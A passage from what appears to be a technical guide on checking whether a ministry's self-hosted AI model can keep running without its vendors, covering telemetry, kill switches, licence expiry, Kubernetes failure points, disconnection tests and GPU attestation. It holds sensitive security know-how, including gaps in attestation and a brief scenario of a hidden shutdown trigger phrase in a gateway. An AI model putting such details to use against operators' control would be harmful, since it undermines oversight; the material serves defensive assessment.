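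A program called an agent runs on each server and sends data to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer can view them. NVIDIA lists power use, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and the state of the network links, and says the agent collects only machine data. The agent also sends signed evidence about the GPUs' firmware for verification. The documented data don't include prompts but would show how busy the ministry is. NVIDIA also gathers anonymous fault data from all its users to help predict failures. NVIDIA's *Settings* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change.

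The agent is read-only and its source code is public, so the ministry can check both the code and the traffic. However, NVIDIA's *Usage* instructs customers to run its commands with administrator rights. Whether the agent is harmless therefore depends on its code, which an update could change. A read-only agent also does not limit the GPU driver, which has far greater powers.

The operator has to enrol a server with a token before the server can send data to NVIDIA. A single command removes the stored credentials and stops the export. An offline mode writes the data to local files.

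For some companies, though, the service is no longer optional in practice. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region must register with the service to become official NVIDIA cloud partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the service. The requirement is meant to combat smuggling by verifying the identity and location of GPUs for audits by the US export-control agency. The service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

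The agent can't switch anything off, but its telemetry may affect whether a provider gets more chips. An executive at one NVIDIA partner told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped win approval for GPUs in Malaysia.

The announced requirement doesn't cover a ministry that runs its own GPUs, but it could apply if the ministry rented them from a neocloud or if its operator also rented out GPUs to others. The assessor should check the supply contract as well as the agent's settings, since the operator may be able to unenrol with one command even if the contract forbids it.

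### Why the operator needs its own telemetry

Blocking all telemetry would be a mistake. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe a system, decide what to do and act on it). On this view, an operator that can't see the state of its own system doesn't control it, regardless of its contracts. The ministry's operator would be unable to restore service within five days of a driver fault if the vendor alone could see the error reports.

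The operator can get this information without sending it abroad. In CNCF's example, each region keeps its own logs and measurements, and the portal fetches them directly rather than through the central control plane. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, remote export from its agent is optional, and the operator's own monitoring tools can collect the data from a local address.

The best argument for sharing telemetry is that the vendor sees many more faults. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, the ministry would see about three failures among its 64, while a vendor monitoring 100,000 would see 5,000 and could recognise a rare pattern much sooner. The operator can get some of that benefit by keeping telemetry locally and sending the vendor only the records of a fault the operator can't explain, after checking them for prompts and keys. Diagnosis will probably take longer, and the vendor won't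 be able to warn the ministry about failures that the operator hasn't noticed.

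## Finding kill switches and running with the connection cut

An outsider can stop the ministry's model with a command kill switch, such as a shutdown command sent by a support engineer. They can also use an expiry kill switch, which means letting a licence, login token or certificate lapse when the software needs it and only they can renew it. Cutting the cable blocks the commands but also prevents renewals, so the model will stop when something it needs expires.

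An expiry date can stop a system without anyone intending it. In December 2018, mobile networks in several countries, including O2 in Britain and SoftBank in Japan, lost data service because a certificate in Ericsson's software had expired.

To find command switches, the assessor looks for open routes and for accounts or keys that the system would obey. To find expiry switches, the assessor looks for dates. Suppose a licence lasts L days, the software renews it every R days, and the software keeps working for a grace period of G days after the licence expires. If contact ends just before a renewal is due, the system keeps running for

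L − R + G days.

A 90-day licence that the software renews every 30 days, with no grace period, guarantees only 60 days of operation after the connection is cut, because the cut could come just before a renewal. To guarantee 90 days on the same renewal schedule, the ministry would need a 120-day licence.

### Who can stop the system, and at which level

*AI Kill Switches*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how someone could shut down an AI system that is causing harm (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). It places the possible switches at different levels, from the hardware and buildings up to the software and communications that let the system act. Each level has "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the technology's developers nor its owners. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. On a network, for example,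 it can block one address or cut the connections among many addresses.

CSET wrote this for policymakers who want to be able to stop a dangerous system. An assessor can use the same approach to find everyone who could stop a system that the ministry wants to keep running.

| Level at the ministry | Who can act | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Data centre | Disconnect one rack | Cut power to the room |
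| Servers | Anyone who can log in to the management controllers | Switch off one server | Switch off all eight |
| Network | Operator, data centre, internet provider | Block one address | Disconnect the gateway |
| Orchestration software | Operator, and the vendor through licences and updates | Delete one copy of the model | Refuse to start any copy |
| Accounts | Whoever runs the login service | Suspend one user | Refuse every login |

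Broad stops are usually easier to carry out but do more collateral damage. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend working out where an incident comes from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who owns that stop and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The operator should have these answers ready, because anyone who claims to control a system should be able to shut it down.

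Losing the control plane can take away the ability to stop a model. According to Kubernetes' *Troubleshooting Clusters*, when the API server is down nobody can start, update or stop programs through it, but existing ones keep running. The ministry might then be unable to switch off a misbehaving model with its usual controls. The operator should rehearse a stop that doesn't depend on the control plane, such as disconnecting the gateway or cutting power to the servers.

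### Stop points in Kubernetes

Most failures in a Kubernetes cluster leave running programs alone and only prevent new ones from starting.

| Stop point | Copies of the model already running | New copies and restarts |
|---|---|---|
| API server unreachable | Continue | Blocked |
| Admission check refuses or doesn't reply | Continue | Usually blocked |
| Image registry unreachable | Continue | Blocked if the server has no local copy it may use |
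| Login service unreachable | Continue, but people can't log in | Automatic restarts continue |
| Licence expired | Depends on the software | Depends on the software |
| Control-plane certificates expired | Usually continue | Blocked |
| Outside content filter unreachable | Continue, but the gateway may refuse every request | The same |

At the ministry, a blocked restart soon becomes an outage, since the operator shuts the model down every night.

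AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* explains what happens when servers lose contact with the API server. The kubelet, the agent on each server, can't receive orders to remove programs, so they keep running. If the server restarts, however, the kubelet needs to get its list of programs from the API server. Without a connection, it starts nothing, and an engineer can't use the usual local tools to start the programs by hand. The kubelet can still start static pods, which are programs defined in a file on the server itself. AWS generally advises against running applications this way and recommends keeping several copies on different servers.

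A partial cut can be more confusing than a complete one. By default, the control plane waits 40 seconds before it marks a server that has stopped responding as unhealthy, and another five minutes before it replaces that server's programs elsewhere. It cancels these replacements if at least 55% of the servers are unreachable. With eight servers in one group, losing contact with four (50%) triggers replacements, but losing contact with five (62.5%) doesn't. When four are cut off, the other four may have no free GPUs for the new copies, and the originals are still running on the servers that the control plane can't reach.

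An admission check can block new programs even when the API server is working. Some checks run as separate services, and Kubernetes by default rejects a request if the service doesn't reply. A vendor that hosts a required check abroad can therefore prevent every new copy of the model from starting. If the check covers all changes to the cluster, the operator may have to disable it before repairing anything.

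Small configuration details determine whether a server needs the image registry to start a program. Kubernetes' *Images* explains that if the operator identifies an image by its hash or a fixed version number, a server normally uses the copy on its own disk. If the image's name ends in "latest" or has no version, the server contacts the registry at every launch, even when it already has the files. Kubernetes' *KEP-2535*, a design proposal, says this puts the registry "in the critical path of starting a container". Since version 1.35, Kubernetes also checks by default whether a program is entitled to use an image that the server downloaded earlier. A password that worked before still works offline, but a new one requires a fresh download. An operator who changes the registry password during a dispute with the vendor, which would normally be sensible, could therefore block its own restarts.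 A registry inside the data centre avoids this problem.

AWS compares three ways for administrators to log in to a cluster that has lost its connection. AWS's own identity service doesn't work. Another company's login service works only if the cluster can reach it over the local network. Client certificates work because the API server checks them itself, but the operator has to create one before the connection is cut. Nobody can revoke this certificate individually, so it should expire soon and be kept in a safe.

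Certificates inside the cluster also expire. In clusters installed with kubeadm, a common installation tool, most certificates last one year by default and the certificate authority lasts ten, according to Kubernetes' *Certificate Management with kubeadm*. The command "kubeadm certs check-expiration" lists the dates. Kubeadm renews the certificates whenever the operator upgrades the control plane, so they don't expire in a cluster that is upgraded every few months, but they might if the vendor withholds new versions.

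When a Kubernetes cluster's certificates expire, its API server can no longer reach its database and its scheduler can no longer place programs, according to *Kubernetes certificate expiry*. Juniper's *Renew kubeadm-managed Certificates Manually* reports that programs in one of Juniper's own products fail to start after a year for this reason. Renewing all the certificates takes one command and a restart of the control plane, but it requires the certificate authority's key. A vendor that keeps this key from the operator can prevent renewal, so the key is a kill switch as well as a way to create administrators.

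Content filters are easy to overlook because they are not part of Kubernetes. Traefik's *The Five Levels of AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that some organisations run everything else themselves but send prompts to a safety filter in somebody else's cloud. Traefik sells gateway software and benefits from this warning, but the warning is easy to check. If the ministry's gateway rejects every prompt that the filter hasn't cleared, the filter's provider can stop the service without touching the model.

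### What happens when an NVIDIA licence lapses

NVIDIA's vGPU software lets virtual machines share a physical GPU or use a whole one. Each virtual machine needs a licence, which it requests from a licence server when it starts and returns when it shuts down. NVIDIA's *Licensing* gives two grace periods:

| Situation | Full performance for | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine starts and can't get a licence | 20 minutes | Computing falls to an idle level |
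| A licensed virtual machine loses contact with the licence server | 7 days by default | Performance degrades until it gets a licence again |

NVIDIA's older *About GRID Licensing Reference* says that an unlicensed virtual GPU eventually loses CUDA, the software layer that most AI programs use to run on NVIDIA's chips. Under either description, a large model would be useless. Performance returns as soon as the machine gets a licence.

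At the ministry, the grace period depends on what the operator's nightly shutdown stops. If it stops only the model, the virtual machines keep their licences and have a grace period of seven days. If it also switches off the virtual machines, they have to request new licences in the morning, and the model has a grace period of 20 minutes.

This cut-off may not affect the ministry. NVIDIA enforces the licence through software for virtual machines that use vGPU, so containers that run directly on the physical servers would keep working. The assessor can check by running "nvidia-smi -q" inside the machine that runs the model. On a licensed virtual GPU, the output includes the licence's status and expiry date.

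A customer that uses vGPU can choose between NVIDIA's cloud licence service and a "delegated" one that it hosts itself. With the delegated service, the customer can change the seven-day period. NVIDIA also offers licences tied to a single machine. Hosting the licence server locally removes the immediate dependence on NVIDIA's cloud, but the assessor should ask how long the server can keep issuing licences without a new file from NVIDIA.

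### Designing the disconnection test

A disconnection test shows which of these stop points the deployment depends on. CNCF suggests asking whether a team could keep operating a workload, rebuild it and move it elsewhere if the vendor's hosted service disappeared tomorrow. In many tests, the team cuts the connection, watches the model answer prompts for a while, and reconnects. This checks only whether the workload keeps operating, and would miss most of the failures in the Kubernetes table.

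AWS advises customers to test each application in its own environment, and publishes test procedures that they can copy. For the ministry, the test could run as follows:

1. List every licence, token and certificate with its expiry date, make backups, and write down what should keep working.
2. Start a script that sends the model a prompt every minute through the normal gateway.
3. Cut every outside route, including the management network, mobile modems, name lookups and time signals. Leave the network taps running to record what the programs try to contact.
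4. Let the nightly shutdown happen, and see whether the first request of the morning succeeds.
5. Restart a copy of the model, then the gateway, a virtual machine if there are any, a server and the API server. Finally, switch off the whole cluster and start it from cold.
6. Disconnect one server from the others for at least ten minutes, then five servers. Restart one while it is cut off.
7. Log in as a civil servant and as an administrator, with no session left over from before the cut. Try the emergency certificate too.
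8. Create a new account, install a patch that the operator has signed, and rebuild a server on a blank disk from local copies.
9. Reconnect, and record what each program sends and receives.

The cold start in step 5 can expose circular dependencies that go unnoticed while some part of the system is always running. For example, if the local registry runs on the cluster, the cluster may need the registry to be running already before it can start the registry.

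For each failure, the assessor records the time, the error message, the component that caused it, whether running work stopped or only a restart failed, and whether the operator's staff could fix it without outside help. The vendor's engineers should not attend or advise during the test, since even a phone call to them is an outside connection.

The test itself can cause problems. NVIDIA (2025) warns that if virtual machines lose power without being shut down properly, their licences can stay checked out for seven days. If the ministry's machines get new network identities when they restart, a day of forced crashes could use up all its licences. AWS's *Host credentials through network disconnections* notes that servers may reconnect at different times, and that Kubernetes may move programs from those that return late to those that return early.

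### Moving the clock forward

To see what would expire during a year without a connection, the operator can build a small copy of the system on a spare server, since few ministries would leave the real one cut off for that long. The copy has the same software versions, settings and types of licence, and is isolated from all other machines. It gets its time from a local clock that the assessor controls.

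The assessor should advance this clock in steps, for example 30 days at a time. After each step, the assessor should let the copy run for a while, then repeat the restarts and logins. Some certificates renew automatically shortly before they expire. If the clock jumps a whole year at once, they expire before they can renew, and the copy fails in a way that the real system would not.

A failure on the copy needs an explanation before it counts against the vendor, because some licence software won't run if it detects that the clock has been changed. A success can also mislead, because a hardware security module may have its own clock and a licence may count hours of use, and moving the date changes neither. Nor does it affect a licence server that keeps its own time, unless that server is part of the copy. The assessor can compare the results with the list of expiry dates from the first step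 of the disconnection test, and ask the vendor about any licence that has no date.

### A timetable for the ministry

Suppose the operator has moved the registry, login service and content filter into the data centre, and runs the model directly on the physical servers. The orchestration software needs a licence that lasts 90 days and renews every 30. Once the licence expires, the software no longer starts new copies of anything. The licence last renewed on 1 January 2027, and the operator last upgraded Kubernetes on 1 September 2026.

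The operator cuts the connection on Monday 11 January and restores it 72 hours later. Every restart and login works, so the ministry announces that its AI can run without the outside world. If the connection had stayed cut, the following would have happened:

| What expires | Date | Days after the cut | Effect | What the operator can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration licence | 1 April 2027 | 80 | No new copies start | Nothing, unless the contract provides an offline licence |
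| The gateway's public web certificate, issued 1 December 2026 | 19 June 2027 | 159 | Browsers reject the gateway | Issue a certificate from the ministry's own authority |
| Kubernetes certificates | 1 September 2027 | 233 | The control plane stops working | Renew them with the local key |
| Kubernetes certificate authority | August 2036 | Over 3,500 | The cluster rejects every certificate from that authority | Replace the authority by hand |

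Civil servants would still get answers on the afternoon of 1 April, but after the nightly shutdown the first request on 2 April would fail.

The ministry wanted assurance that the vendor can't stop the model within 90 days of losing contact. The 72-hour test seemed to support this, but the licence expires before then. In this example the system lasts 80 days, and it would have lasted only 60 if the cut had come just before the next renewal on 31 January. The operator could have learned this from the licence terms without cutting the connection. The ministry can ask for a 120-day licence, a 30-day grace period, or a licence that never expires.

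The web certificate in the table will become a more pressing problem. Industry rules have limited public web certificates to 200 days since 15 March 2026, and the limit will fall to 100 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2027. A service that only the ministry's own computers use doesn't need a public certificate.

If the ministry had used NVIDIA's virtual GPUs with the cloud licence service, the seven-day grace period would also have outlasted the 72-hour test. But restarting one virtual machine during the test would have revealed the problem after 20 minutes.

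### Products sold for disconnected use

A ministry can also buy a cloud product designed to run without a connection. Microsoft's Azure Local runs Azure-style services on a customer's own servers. The ordinary version has to contact Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm. In February 2026 Microsoft announced the general availability of a version that has a local control plane and can run with limited connectivity or fully isolated from the internet.

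Customers still need Microsoft's approval to buy disconnected operations for Azure Local. They must have a valid business need, an eligible customer agreement and approved hardware, including at least three servers just for management. Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* describes a file containing licensing information that customers need to activate the system. Customers choose between an annual term and a single two-month trial. The instructions don't explain what the system does when the term ends, so a buyer should ask Microsoft, then test the answer on a copy of the system by setting the clock forward past that date.

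In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn’t* argued that a product that needs Microsoft's approval is hardly sovereign. It also reported that Microsoft's Kubernetes service failed completely in isolated deployments and that the product could run on only about one rack of servers. A larger version existed but required a permanent connection to Microsoft. In July, Gaynor (2026) also called the requirements burdensome in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*, but thought the product could suit customers with specific security needs or isolated sites.

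The approval requirement is a weaker objection than the technical ones, at least for a system already in operation. Microsoft's power to refuse a sale doesn't let it stop an installed system, though it could matter when the ministry wants to expand or renew. The technical limits have also been changing. In spring 2026, Microsoft listed GPUs as unsupported for its Kubernetes service on disconnected systems, which would have ruled out that service for the ministry's model. Later that year, Microsoft announced on its *adaptive cloud* blog the general release of Foundry Local, which runs AI models on Azure Local with GPU support and works in "supported disconnected environments". A buyer should have Microsoft specify in writing which combinations of GPUs and software that phrase covers.

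Google sells an air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud, which it describes as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Customers download the software on a connected computer, carry it to the isolated site on a portable drive and check its hash. Google surveys the site beforehand and designs the system, and a hardware supplier ships the racks. Google says a production system needs at least four racks, far more than the ministry needs for eight servers. Either Google or a partner can manage the system. If Google's staff run it on site, Google still controls it even though it has no outside connection.

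With either product, the customer still depends on the supplier for patches and spare parts. The ministry should ask each supplier for the record of a long disconnection test, including cold starts, at a site of similar size.

### Triggers that a test can miss

No test can rule out a hidden trigger that it didn't set off. A program might stop on a particular date, after a certain number of requests, or when it receives a secret command. Kill switches built into chips are even harder to rule out, because few outsiders can inspect a chip's design.

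Date triggers are the easiest to look for. Setting the copy's clock to each date in the next five years and running it for ten minutes each time would take about 13 days. This test would reveal a program that stops soon after starting on a given date, but not one that stops only later in the day.

For other triggers, engineers can read the source code, concentrating on the places where a program checks the time, reads a licence, contacts another machine or shuts itself down. They should also confirm that the source matches the version on the cluster, by rebuilding the program or by some other method. This review works best on small programs. A GPU driver is very large, and much of it may be available only as compiled files. A skilled attacker would also disguise a trigger as an ordinary bug.

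Any update can add a new trigger, so the operator should repeat a short version of the test after each major update and the full version every year. Some tests should be unannounced, so that nobody can renew a licence the day before.

The operator can also leave the connection cut permanently and carry in updates by hand. This blocks most secret commands. But if the gateway's software were built to shut down on reading a certain phrase, anyone who knew the phrase could stop the service by putting it in a letter that a civil servant asks the model to summarise. The operator should therefore keep an older version of the gateway, or one from a different supplier, ready to start on a spare server.

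## Reading an attestation report

Attestation is the hardware's signed report on the software it loaded. It usually accompanies a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates and encrypts a running program.

### What a TEE protects

The hypervisor, the software that divides a server among virtual machines, can normally read and change their memory, and so can anyone who administers it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX put a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that no software can read, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. SEV-SNP also protects against tampering. According to AMD (2020), a virtual machine that reads its private memory should either find the value it last wrote there or get an error.

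At the ministry, this would stop the operator's administrators and the vendor's support engineers from reading letters out of a server's memory. It wouldn't protect letters on the disk or the network, which need their own encryption. It also wouldn't stop software inside the virtual machine from copying letters abroad. AMD's design assumes that the chip, its firmware and everything inside the virtual machine are trustworthy. These make up the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work as intended for a security claim to hold.

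A user can't tell from a model's answers whether the model runs in a TEE. An administrator could start the right software in an ordinary virtual machine, where the hypervisor can read its data, or start altered software in a genuine TEE, where that software can leak the data. ANSSI therefore wants attestation to cover both the hardware and the code.

### Who does what

The usual names for the parties come from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Suppose the ministry moves its model into eight virtual machines, each on a separate server and using all eight of that server's NVIDIA GPUs.

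| Role | Task | At the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | Each virtual machine, with its processor and GPUs |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | A computer that the ministry or the assessor runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The service that releases the key to the stored prompts |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | AMD or Intel for the processors, NVIDIA for the GPUs |
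| Reference value provider | Supplies the known good hashes | NVIDIA for GPU firmware, the ministry for its own software |

One party can have several roles. NVIDIA vouches for its GPUs, publishes their reference values and offers a cloud service that acts as verifier. The ministry can't replace NVIDIA as endorser, but it can run the verifier itself. It shouldn't leave verification to the operator, whose claim is being tested.

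The ministry also needs to know who sets the verifier's rules, because anyone who can add a hash to the approved list can make altered software pass. For its own software, the ministry can get the hash from a reproducible build, which lets others confirm it.

### One report, step by step

AMD's guide for SEV-SNP, by Dewey and Gonzalez Villalobos (2023), *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV*, includes program code for most of the following steps.

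1. The verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a fresh random number.
2. The virtual machine requests a report from the secure processor, a separate small processor on the AMD chip. It can add 64 bytes of its own data, and includes the nonce there.
3. The secure processor adds the measurement, a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory, which it computed at launch. It also adds the chip's ID and firmware versions, then signs the report with a key derived from secrets unique to the chip.
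4. The verifier gets the chip's certificate from AMD and checks the chain. AMD's root key signed an intermediate key, which signed the chip's key.
5. The verifier checks that the certificate and the report give the same chip ID and firmware versions, and that the chip's key signed the report.
6. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, the measurement with the reference value, and the firmware versions with the oldest ones the ministry accepts.
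7. The relying party receives the result and decides what to do, such as releasing a key.

Without the nonce, the operator could save a good report, change the software and then present the old report. The verifier should also compare the chip ID with a list of the ministry's processors, since a genuine AMD chip in someone else's building can produce an equally valid signature. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point with the example of a firm that may want to admit only its own laptops, even if every laptop from the same manufacturer passes the check.

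The measurement may cover less than the ministry expects. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) notes that on SEV-SNP it typically covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the operating system. Someone could then replace the operating system without changing the measurement. One remedy is to put hashes of the operating system's core (the kernel) and its startup settings into the firmware before launch. The firmware stops the startup if the files don't match the hashes, and false hashes would change the measurement. The operating system can then check the disk in the same way.

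Intel's TDX has a launch measurement too, plus four registers for software that loads later. Software can't overwrite these registers, but only extend them:

new value = hash(old value followed by the hash of the next component)

Loading an altered component gives a different final value, and loading something else afterwards can't practically restore the approved one. Eisoldt and colleagues describe typical uses of the registers, such as one for the kernel and one for its settings. The last register is free for events after startup, so the ministry's software could use it to record the hash of the model's weights. Intel's signing process also differs in that a separate small TEE on the same machine signs the report, and its certificates lead back to Intel.

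### Adding the GPUs

Most of the model's computation runs on GPUs, outside the processor's TEE. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks the server from reading their protected memory and encrypts data travelling between the virtual machine and the GPU. This mode requires a processor with a TEE. In *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, the processor is the trust anchor and the verifier checks the GPU's evidence alongside the processor's measurement.

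Outsiders know some details of the H100's design from the reconstruction in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs its reports. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, and checks with NVIDIA that none has been revoked. It then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference file for each, and compares the report's measurements with those in the files. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

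The "driver" measurements in this report don't cover the whole driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the GPU still passed after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explains that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver program that runs on the processor. That program handles the keys for the encrypted connection, so an altered version could leak them. The ministry must therefore make sure that the processor's measurement, or the chain of checks that starts from it, covers the driver.

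The verifier also needs evidence that the processor and the GPUs are in the same machine. Otherwise the operator could present a good processor report from one machine and good GPU reports from another. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that binds the GPU's report into the user-data field of the processor's report. That field has only 64 bytes, enough for a hash of the GPU's report but not the report itself. The processor's signature then covers both, and the measured software inside the virtual machine ensures that the GPU's report comes from the GPU the virtual machine is using.

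Eight GPUs in one server usually exchange data through switches, which the evidence doesn't fully cover. On NVIDIA's B300 servers, software on the host configures the switches, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a customer's virtual machine can't verify that software or the routes it sets. The paper also found that in confidential mode, calculations on the GPU ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but the model's overall throughput fell by 13–27%, mainly because of the encrypted transfers between processor and GPU.

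### Depending on the chip makers' services

Intel's cloud service can check the processor and the GPUs together. It verifies the TDX evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. Each request can cover up to eight GPUs (Intel, 2026), so the ministry would need eight requests for its 64. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns no result at all. NVIDIA's service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, so the assessor should add this traffic to the list of data flows leaving the ministry.

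The ministry can avoid some of this by running a local verifier. AMD lets a server's administrator store the processor's certificates on the server, so the virtual machine doesn't have to request them from AMD. NVIDIA's reference files are public, according to the IETF, so the ministry can download them in advance. But an offline verifier can't detect that NVIDIA has revoked a certificate since the last download.

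Reference files can also expire. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the GPU's certificates are valid until 9999, but the certificates for its two reference files expire in October and December 2027. After those dates, a verifier that requires valid certificates would reject the GPU even if its firmware hadn't changed. If the model can't start without a positive result, these dates belong on the ministry's list of expiry switches.

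### Releasing a key only to approved software

A failed check stops altered software from running only if somebody acts on the result. The ministry can automate the response by withholding a key the software needs whenever the check fails.

1. The virtual machine starts without any secrets, because the server's administrator can read its files before launch.
2. It creates a key pair and requests a report that includes a hash of the nonce and its new public key.
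3. The ministry's key-release service checks the report and looks for the measurement on its approved list.
4. If everything passes, the service encrypts the disk key with the virtual machine's public key. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.
5. The virtual machine unlocks the disk. If the check fails, the disk stays encrypted.

The vendor could still publish an altered gateway, and the operator could install it. The altered gateway couldn't open stored letters, but it could read new ones as they arrived. The ministry should therefore run the gateway in a TEE as well, and release the private key for the gateway's web certificate in the same way. The civil servants' browsers would then reject an altered gateway because it wouldn't have that key.

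Attestation gives the ministry control as well as information, because the ministry decides which software gets the key. A developer can use the same mechanism to keep its model's weights from a customer. Changes to the approved list should need signatures from several people, as updates do. In October 2025 ANSSI knew of no hardware security module that could verify these reports itself, so a separate program has to do it, and that program needs protection too.

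Every software update changes the measurement. If the operator installs a new driver and nobody approves the new hash, the model won't get its key when it restarts after the nightly shutdown. During an update, the ministry can approve both the old and the new version, but it should withdraw approval of the old one afterwards. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, with its known flaws, and still receive the key.

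Removing a hash doesn't affect a virtual machine that already has the key in memory. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* repeats the attestation at intervals, which would at least reveal a machine that no longer passes.

### One unexpected GPU out of 64

Suppose the ministry checks its 64 GPUs, and 63 report the approved firmware version while one on the sixth server reports a different version. The release service withholds that server's key. Because the server's virtual machine uses all eight of its GPUs, the one mismatch makes all eight unavailable, which is 12.5% of the ministry's capacity.

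The assessor should save the complete report before anyone restarts the server or reinstalls the firmware, since either could destroy evidence. The assessor should then repeat the check with a new nonce and look at the individual results, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines.

| Possible cause | What the results might show | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's approved list is out of date | Only the version differs | Look for the version in NVIDIA's list of supported combinations and in the operator's change records |
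| An update missed this GPU, or reached only this one | Only the version differs | Compare the update logs of all eight servers |
| A technician replaced the card | The device ID is also new | Check the repair records and the card's serial number |
| Somebody reinstalled old firmware with a known flaw | The version is older, and NVIDIA may have revoked its reference file's certificate | Check who logged in to the management controller and who ran the firmware tool |
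| The verifier couldn't get the reference file | The field for fetching the file is "false" | Try again, or download the file on another network |
| Somebody replayed or swapped a report | The nonce is wrong, or two GPUs have the same device ID | Repeat the check with a second verifier |
| The firmware is altered or the hardware is faulty | The signature or the measurements don't match | Isolate the server, compare the raw report with the reference file, and ask NVIDIA to investigate |

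NVIDIA's verifier can give the same result for several of these causes because it selects the reference file using the version the GPU reports. Genuine old firmware therefore matches its own reference file. Unless NVIDIA has revoked that file's certificate, only the ministry's rule about which versions it accepts will catch the old version.

According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading H100-generation servers running Secure AI from firmware package 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the sixth server previously had 1.8.0 and now has 1.7.1, a routine rollback is an unlikely explanation.

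Even failed measurements can have a harmless cause. NVIDIA can repair some H100-generation GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise this change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU can fail attestation. Once the ministry approves the virtual machine's new measurement, the operator can install a newer driver and repeat the check. The assessor should still ask for the repair record, because an operator could cite the advisory to explain away a real problem.

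### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular hash and signed a statement about it after the verifier sent the nonce. It also proves which model the chip is and which firmware it was running. Both conclusions assume that the chip works as designed and that nobody has stolen its key.

A report signed today can contain a launch measurement from three weeks ago if the virtual machine started then. ANSSI warns that software can add memory after launch that the measurement doesn't cover, so an attacker who broke in last week might leave no trace in the report. Asking for a new report every minute wouldn't help, because the launch measurement stays the same until the machine restarts. The ministry's measurements are never more than a day old because of its nightly shutdown. The system can also change immediately after it signs a report,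 as Birkholz and colleagues point out.

The report also doesn't show where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) stresses that attestation for confidential virtual machines certifies what code is running but not where it is running. A chip ID on the ministry's list shows that the ministry bought the chip, but someone could have moved it since.

An attestation report doesn't show who is allowed to replace the software later. If the vendor holds a signing key that the cluster accepts for updates, the report is the same as it would be without that key. Once the vendor installs a new version, the next report will contain a different hash, and the release service could withhold the disk key. But approved software can include a program that downloads and runs new code without changing the launch measurement. For example, a kubelet running inside the virtual machine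 starts whatever programs the Kubernetes control plane assigns to it, and those programs may be able to use keys that the virtual machine already has. The assessor therefore has to find out what the approved software is allowed to load, and check that it rejects anything the operator hasn't approved.

Attestation can't show that nobody will switch the machine off, and TEEs aren't designed to prevent it. AMD explicitly leaves the availability of the virtual machine out of its threat model, the list of attacks that a design is meant to resist. The hypervisor can stop a virtual machine at any time, or never run it. AMD has good reason to allow this, since a virtual machine that nobody could stop might take over the whole server. Gu and colleagues say the same of NVIDIA's confidential mode, in which anyone who controls the host can deny service at will. A vendor with access to the ministry's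 management controllers could therefore turn off all eight servers an hour after they had all produced perfect reports.

Attestation can add a way to stop a system. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware timer that forces a machine to restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. The timer is meant to free machines from malicious software that blocks a restart, but whoever issues the results could trigger restarts by withholding them. At the ministry, the key-release service could similarly prevent the system from starting each morning. A disconnection test should therefore include a cold start with attestation turned on, using only verifiers, certificates and reference files inside the data centre.

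## What attestation leaves to the cloud provider and the chip maker

The ministry owns its servers, so it can choose the virtual firmware whose hash appears in the attestation report. A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine usually can't, because the cloud provider supplies that firmware and often other programs inside the protected machine. This is so even when the customer wants to keep the provider out.

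### Confidential computing at Azure, AWS and Google Cloud

In March 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues examined the confidential virtual machines of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, which then had 31%, 20% and 12% of the cloud market. They assumed that a customer trusts the hardware manufacturer and nobody else. For each service they asked:

- Can the customer tell that a report comes from its own virtual machine and not from one that somebody put in its place?
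- Which software do the measurements cover, and can outsiders reproduce them?
- Whose software does the customer have to trust, and can the customer replace it?

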